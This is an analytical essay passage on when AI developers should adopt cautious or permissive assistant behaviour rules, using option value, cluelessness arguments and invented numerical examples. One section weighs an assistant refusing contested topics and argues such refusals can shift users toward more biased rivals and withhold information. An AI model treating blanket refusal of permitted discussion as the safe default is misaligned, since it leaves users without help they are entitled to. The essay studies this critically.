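A developer can have a reason to wait even without a special principle of precaution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for environmental decisions. In Sunstein's account of the argument, authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it, they can still open it later, but they cannot undo clearing it. If they expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, preservation has an extra value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. The OECD stresses that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and also a chance to learn something before deciding.

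As an example, an assistant could follow either of two rules over two periods, with the second period representing the long run. The permissive rule yields 10 units of benefit in each period if it is harmless. With probability p it is harmful, and it then yields −40 in the second period if it has become entrenched by that time. The cautious rule yields 6 in each period and leaves the choice open.

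If the developer starts with the permissive rule and cannot undo it, the expected total is

10 + (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−40) = 20 − 50p

Suppose that the developer can find out which case holds while using the cautious rule, perhaps through a trial with volunteers. It then switches to the permissive rule if that rule is harmless and otherwise stays cautious:

6 + (1 − p) × 10 + p × 6 = 16 − 4p

If only wide use of the permissive rule can reveal the harm, a developer that starts with the cautious rule learns nothing about it. Staying cautious yields a total of 12. Switching without knowing whether the harm will occur yields 16 − 50p, which is always 4 less than starting with the permissive rule. If the developer can undo the permissive rule as soon as the harm appears, starting with that rule yields 20 − 4p.

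| Situation | Permissive rule first | Cautious rule first | Caution wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can learn under the cautious rule | 20 − 50p | 16 − 4p | p is above 8.7% |
| Only wide use reveals the harm | 20 − 50p | 12 | p is above 16% |
| Developer can undo the permissive rule | 20 − 4p | 16 − 4p at best | never |

At p = 10 percent, the permissive rule is worth 15 units. Caution is worth 12 without learning and 15.6 with it. The chance to use new information therefore adds 3.6 units, which makes caution better than the permissive rule.

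Real cases lie between the rows. If a trial has an even chance of revealing the truth, caution is the better choice when p is above 12.5 percent. If the trial is certain to reveal it, but the developer would have an even chance of undoing the harm anyway, the threshold is 17 percent. With a nine-in-ten chance of undoing the harm, it is 87 percent. The thresholds also depend on the size of the harm. With a long-run loss of 10 instead of 40, the first two would be 25 and 40 percent. These numbers are invented, so a developer can use them to see what the decision depends on, but not to make it.

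Different effects of the same rule belong in different rows. Researchers can measure how an opinionated answer affects its reader before they release the rule widely. A fashion for certain words may fade after the model changes, as the fashion for "delve" did. But schools and employers adapt only once use is wide, and their changes can be hard to reverse. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and some of the most worrying effects therefore fall in the row where caution is justified only if the probability is above 16 percent.

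The cautious rule can become entrenched too. If people got so used to an assistant without opinions that they rejected any other kind, the developer could be unable to adopt the permissive rule even after learning it was harmless. The threshold would then rise to 16 percent even with a perfect trial. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions also can't be recovered. His earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defended a narrower principle of paying for an option to prevent irreversible harm later. How much to pay depends on what people could lose on each side.

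### Does faster adoption teach people more?

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans argues that uncertainty about harm can be a reason to adopt AI sooner rather than wait. In his two-period model, each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, does damage d. Society learns whether AI is harmful by using it, so the chance of noticing harm in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted AI.

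Suppose b is 1 and d is 2, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could never learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 50 percent. If adoption is reversible, the equations imply that full adoption is best at any chance below about 66 percent, because a planner who discovers harm can stop. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only below about 34 percent, and at 50 percent it is best to start at half scale.

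Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that society learns over time, no matter how little it uses the technology. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists the costs of misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

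Gans is probably right that society cannot find such harms in a laboratory, but in his main model full adoption reveals any harm with certainty. That is unlikely for aggregate effects, because a release to everyone leaves researchers without a comparison group. They may learn more from a release to half the country.

### Do unknown effects cancel out?

The examples so far include a possible bad surprise but no good one. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that nobody can foresee most of the consequences of any act, so an ethics based on consequences gives people no guidance. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) illustrates this with someone helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when both of them meet other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can determine which child it is. Everything that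 child does is then a consequence of the help, and one of the child's descendants might be a dictator.

These consequences do not actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each worth +1 or −1, their sum will on average be about 80 away from zero. Greaves argues that they cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The person deciding should give both the same probability, which leaves only the foreseeable effects to compare.

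Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no evidence either way. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone draws a book from an unknown shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but much less if each color is a separate alternative. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle has limits, since people rightly use it for a coin they know nothing about. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference (2004)* argues that any practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

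If Greaves is right, a developer can ignore the mere possibility that a rule will have terrible effects in fifty years, because the opposite rule might have them too. A case for caution needs some reason to expect that bad surprises are more likely or larger than good ones, or that people can avoid the bad ones without giving up the good ones.

Irreversibility is not automatically a reason for caution, because a good effect can be permanent too. Suppose the permissive rule still has a probability p of becoming entrenched and yielding −40 in the second period, but now has the same probability of becoming entrenched and yielding 60. These two outcomes are equally far from 10, so starting with the permissive rule yields 20 on average, whatever p is. If the cautious developer learns nothing, caution yields at most 16, so it never does better and the 16 percent threshold disappears.

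If the developer can learn under the cautious rule, the result is different:

6 + (1 − 2p) × 10 + p × 6 + p × 60 = 16 + 46p

This exceeds 20 when p is above 8.7 percent, as before. A developer who waits and learns can avoid the bad surprise and accept the good one, provided the good one is still available. So there is still a case for waiting to learn even if good and bad surprises are equally likely, but not for simply holding back.

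Some irreversible effects are accidental losses that have no equivalent accidental gain. For example, a profession can permanently lose a skill when the last people who teach it retire. A developer therefore has more reason to be careful about dependence on AI assistants than about changes in vocabulary.

### Does a shared lean make bad outcomes more likely?

If nobody knows which way an assistant's shared lean will point, its average effect on opinion is zero. The shared lean doesn't make each person's opinion less accurate than independent leans of the same size would. When the truth is a number, a typical lean of 5 points adds 25 to each person's expected squared error, whether or not people share it. A shared lean adds this error by shifting the average opinion, while independent leans add it by spreading opinions out.

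An assistant's lean could also reverse decisions that people make together. Suppose that 52 percent of voters would support an inheritance tax without any lean from their advisers. A single assistant advising all of them, with a typical lean of 5 points that is equally likely to go either way, would have about a 34 percent chance of turning that majority into a minority. With 10,000 independent advisers, the leans would almost cancel and the chance would be practically zero. But human advisers influence one another. If their leans had a correlation of 0.25, the chance would be 21 percent, so only part of the assistant's risk would be new.

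Reversing a vote is bad on average only if the original majority deserved some trust. Suppose a referendum concerns a factual question, such as which of two dams is safer, and the original majority would be right 70 percent of the time. If the lean reverses the result 34 percent of the time, whether or not the majority is right, the winning side is right only 56 percent of the time. If the original majority would be right only half the time, the reversals do no harm on average. The tax question may have no correct answer, but a reversed result would still fail to reflect what voters want. A shared lean therefore creates an asymmetry between harm and benefit in elections and other collective decisions, and a much smaller one in decisions people make separately.

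### When the reasons point both ways

The effects of a behavior rule are seldom as evenly balanced as those in the stories about the old lady. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for harder cases, in which people have some reason to expect that one act will have better long-run effects, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that saves children from malaria by distributing bednets. Saving them probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply assume they are equally strong.

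Similarly, an assistant that volunteers opinions might correct false beliefs that friends and newspapers don't challenge, but it might also shift a whole electorate's opinions in the same direction. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

One response is to keep a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose every value of p from 5 to 20 percent seems reasonable, and the developer can learn under the cautious rule. The range includes the 8.7 percent threshold, so some reasonable estimates favor the permissive rule and others favor caution. Greaves considers several principles for such cases. Under a liberal principle, the developer may choose a rule unless an alternative beats it on every estimate, so both rules are allowed. Under a restrictive principle, the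 developer may not choose a rule if an alternative beats it on even one estimate, so neither is allowed.

The liberal principle seems more useful, since the developer has to release some version of the assistant. Under this principle, uncertainty alone does not require caution. But if the reasonable range were 20 to 40 percent, every estimate would favor the cautious rule, even if only wide use could reveal the harm. Evidence that narrows the range can therefore matter more than agreement about how cautious to be.

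### What would caution require?

A developer who accepts the case for caution still has to decide which policy is cautious. The simplest option is to refuse contested topics. This stops the assistant from influencing users on those topics, but users can still ask a rival. Suppose the assistant's answers shift users' views by 2 points in one direction. After it starts refusing, 30 percent of those who ask go to a rival whose answers shift views by 10 points in the same direction, and the rest get no answer. The average shift among everyone who asks rises from 2 points to 3. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive in an open market.

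Refusal also withholds information. In the experiment with 30 decision tasks, people who used an ordinary chatbot made smaller errors, even though it flattered them. Enríquez and colleagues add that organized public deliberation seldom reaches more than a few hundred people at a time, and that AI could help many more to state their views and understand others. Across many users, refusals could also create a new norm, in which people think it impolite to discuss the subjects an assistant avoids. A subject such as vaccines may look more disputed because the assistant will not discuss it.

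Neutral summaries avoid that, but someone has to decide what goes into them. Enríquez and colleagues report that minority views are often underrepresented in models' training text and in the summaries models write. Suppose any short summary has an 80 percent chance of omitting a certain minority argument. If ten newspapers summarize the debate independently, the chance that all ten omit it is 11 percent. If everyone reads the same assistant's summary, the chance that they all miss the argument is 80 percent. People could become better informed this way and still all know only the same few arguments. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead readers when the evidence strongly favors one side.

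A third possibility is to deliberately give different users different framings or selections of arguments. If each person's opinion shifts by a random 5 points, the shifts cancel across the population, and the standard deviation of opinion rises only from 20 points to 20.6. But each person still gets a slanted answer, and two neighbors who ask the same question may be annoyed to find they were told different things. Random variation is also a poor fit for questions with a right answer. In the simulation of research teams, picking at random among good strategies helped only when the problem split into separate parts. Nobody has tested how varied answers would affect trust in a source that millions of people share.

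Letting users choose an assistant's style does little about a shared lean if most people never open the settings. If 10 percent of users chose a style that removes a 5-point lean, the average lean would still be 4.5 points. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, personalization in its own products can override only guidelines, so users can change the tone but cannot switch off truthfulness by choosing a personality. Tone has social effects too. People who used a flattering assistant for three weeks became slightly less satisfied with their real-life interactions, and their friends would have no say in the setting. Political camps could also move further apart if people choose the style that agrees with them.

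Several competing assistants would reduce the typical shared lean, provided their leans are not too similar. But users may misread agreement among them. Enríquez and colleagues describe correlation neglect, the habit of treating related sources as independent. Suppose three assistants are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all three agree. If their errors were independent, the shared answer would be right about 98 percent of the time. If they learned from the same text and always made the same errors, it would be right only 80 percent of the time, and a user who treated them as independent would be far too confident. Competition may also reward flattery, since users tend to like it. A single developer also cannot create a competitive market by changing its own rules.

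A developer can release a rule gradually without knowing which content is safe. Gradual release allows some of the learning that Gans wants, provides a comparison group, and limits how many people are affected if the rule proves harmful. But if half the country gets a useful rule a year late, that half loses a year of the benefit, and students or firms in the other half may gain a lasting advantage. The comparison also ends when the delay does, so it could give false reassurance about slower effects.

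Expiry dates apply a similar idea to the end of a rule. A rule would lapse after, say, two years unless the developer published evidence for renewing it. This makes it harder for a rule to survive because nobody reviewed it. OpenAI already promises to update its Spec continuously, but that commitment doesn't force it to reconsider any particular default. The developer would have to decide in advance what replaces a lapsed rule, and that choice assigns the burden of proof. The replacement would have effects of its own. Frequent changes would also make the assistant less predictable and annoy users attached to its old manner, just as the loss of GPT-4o annoyed users attached to that model.

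Short expiry dates would also make slow effects harder to study, because researchers cannot observe the ten-year effects of a rule that lapses after two years. A long-term holdout group could stay on the old rule, but researchers would learn only about the effects on the group's own members.
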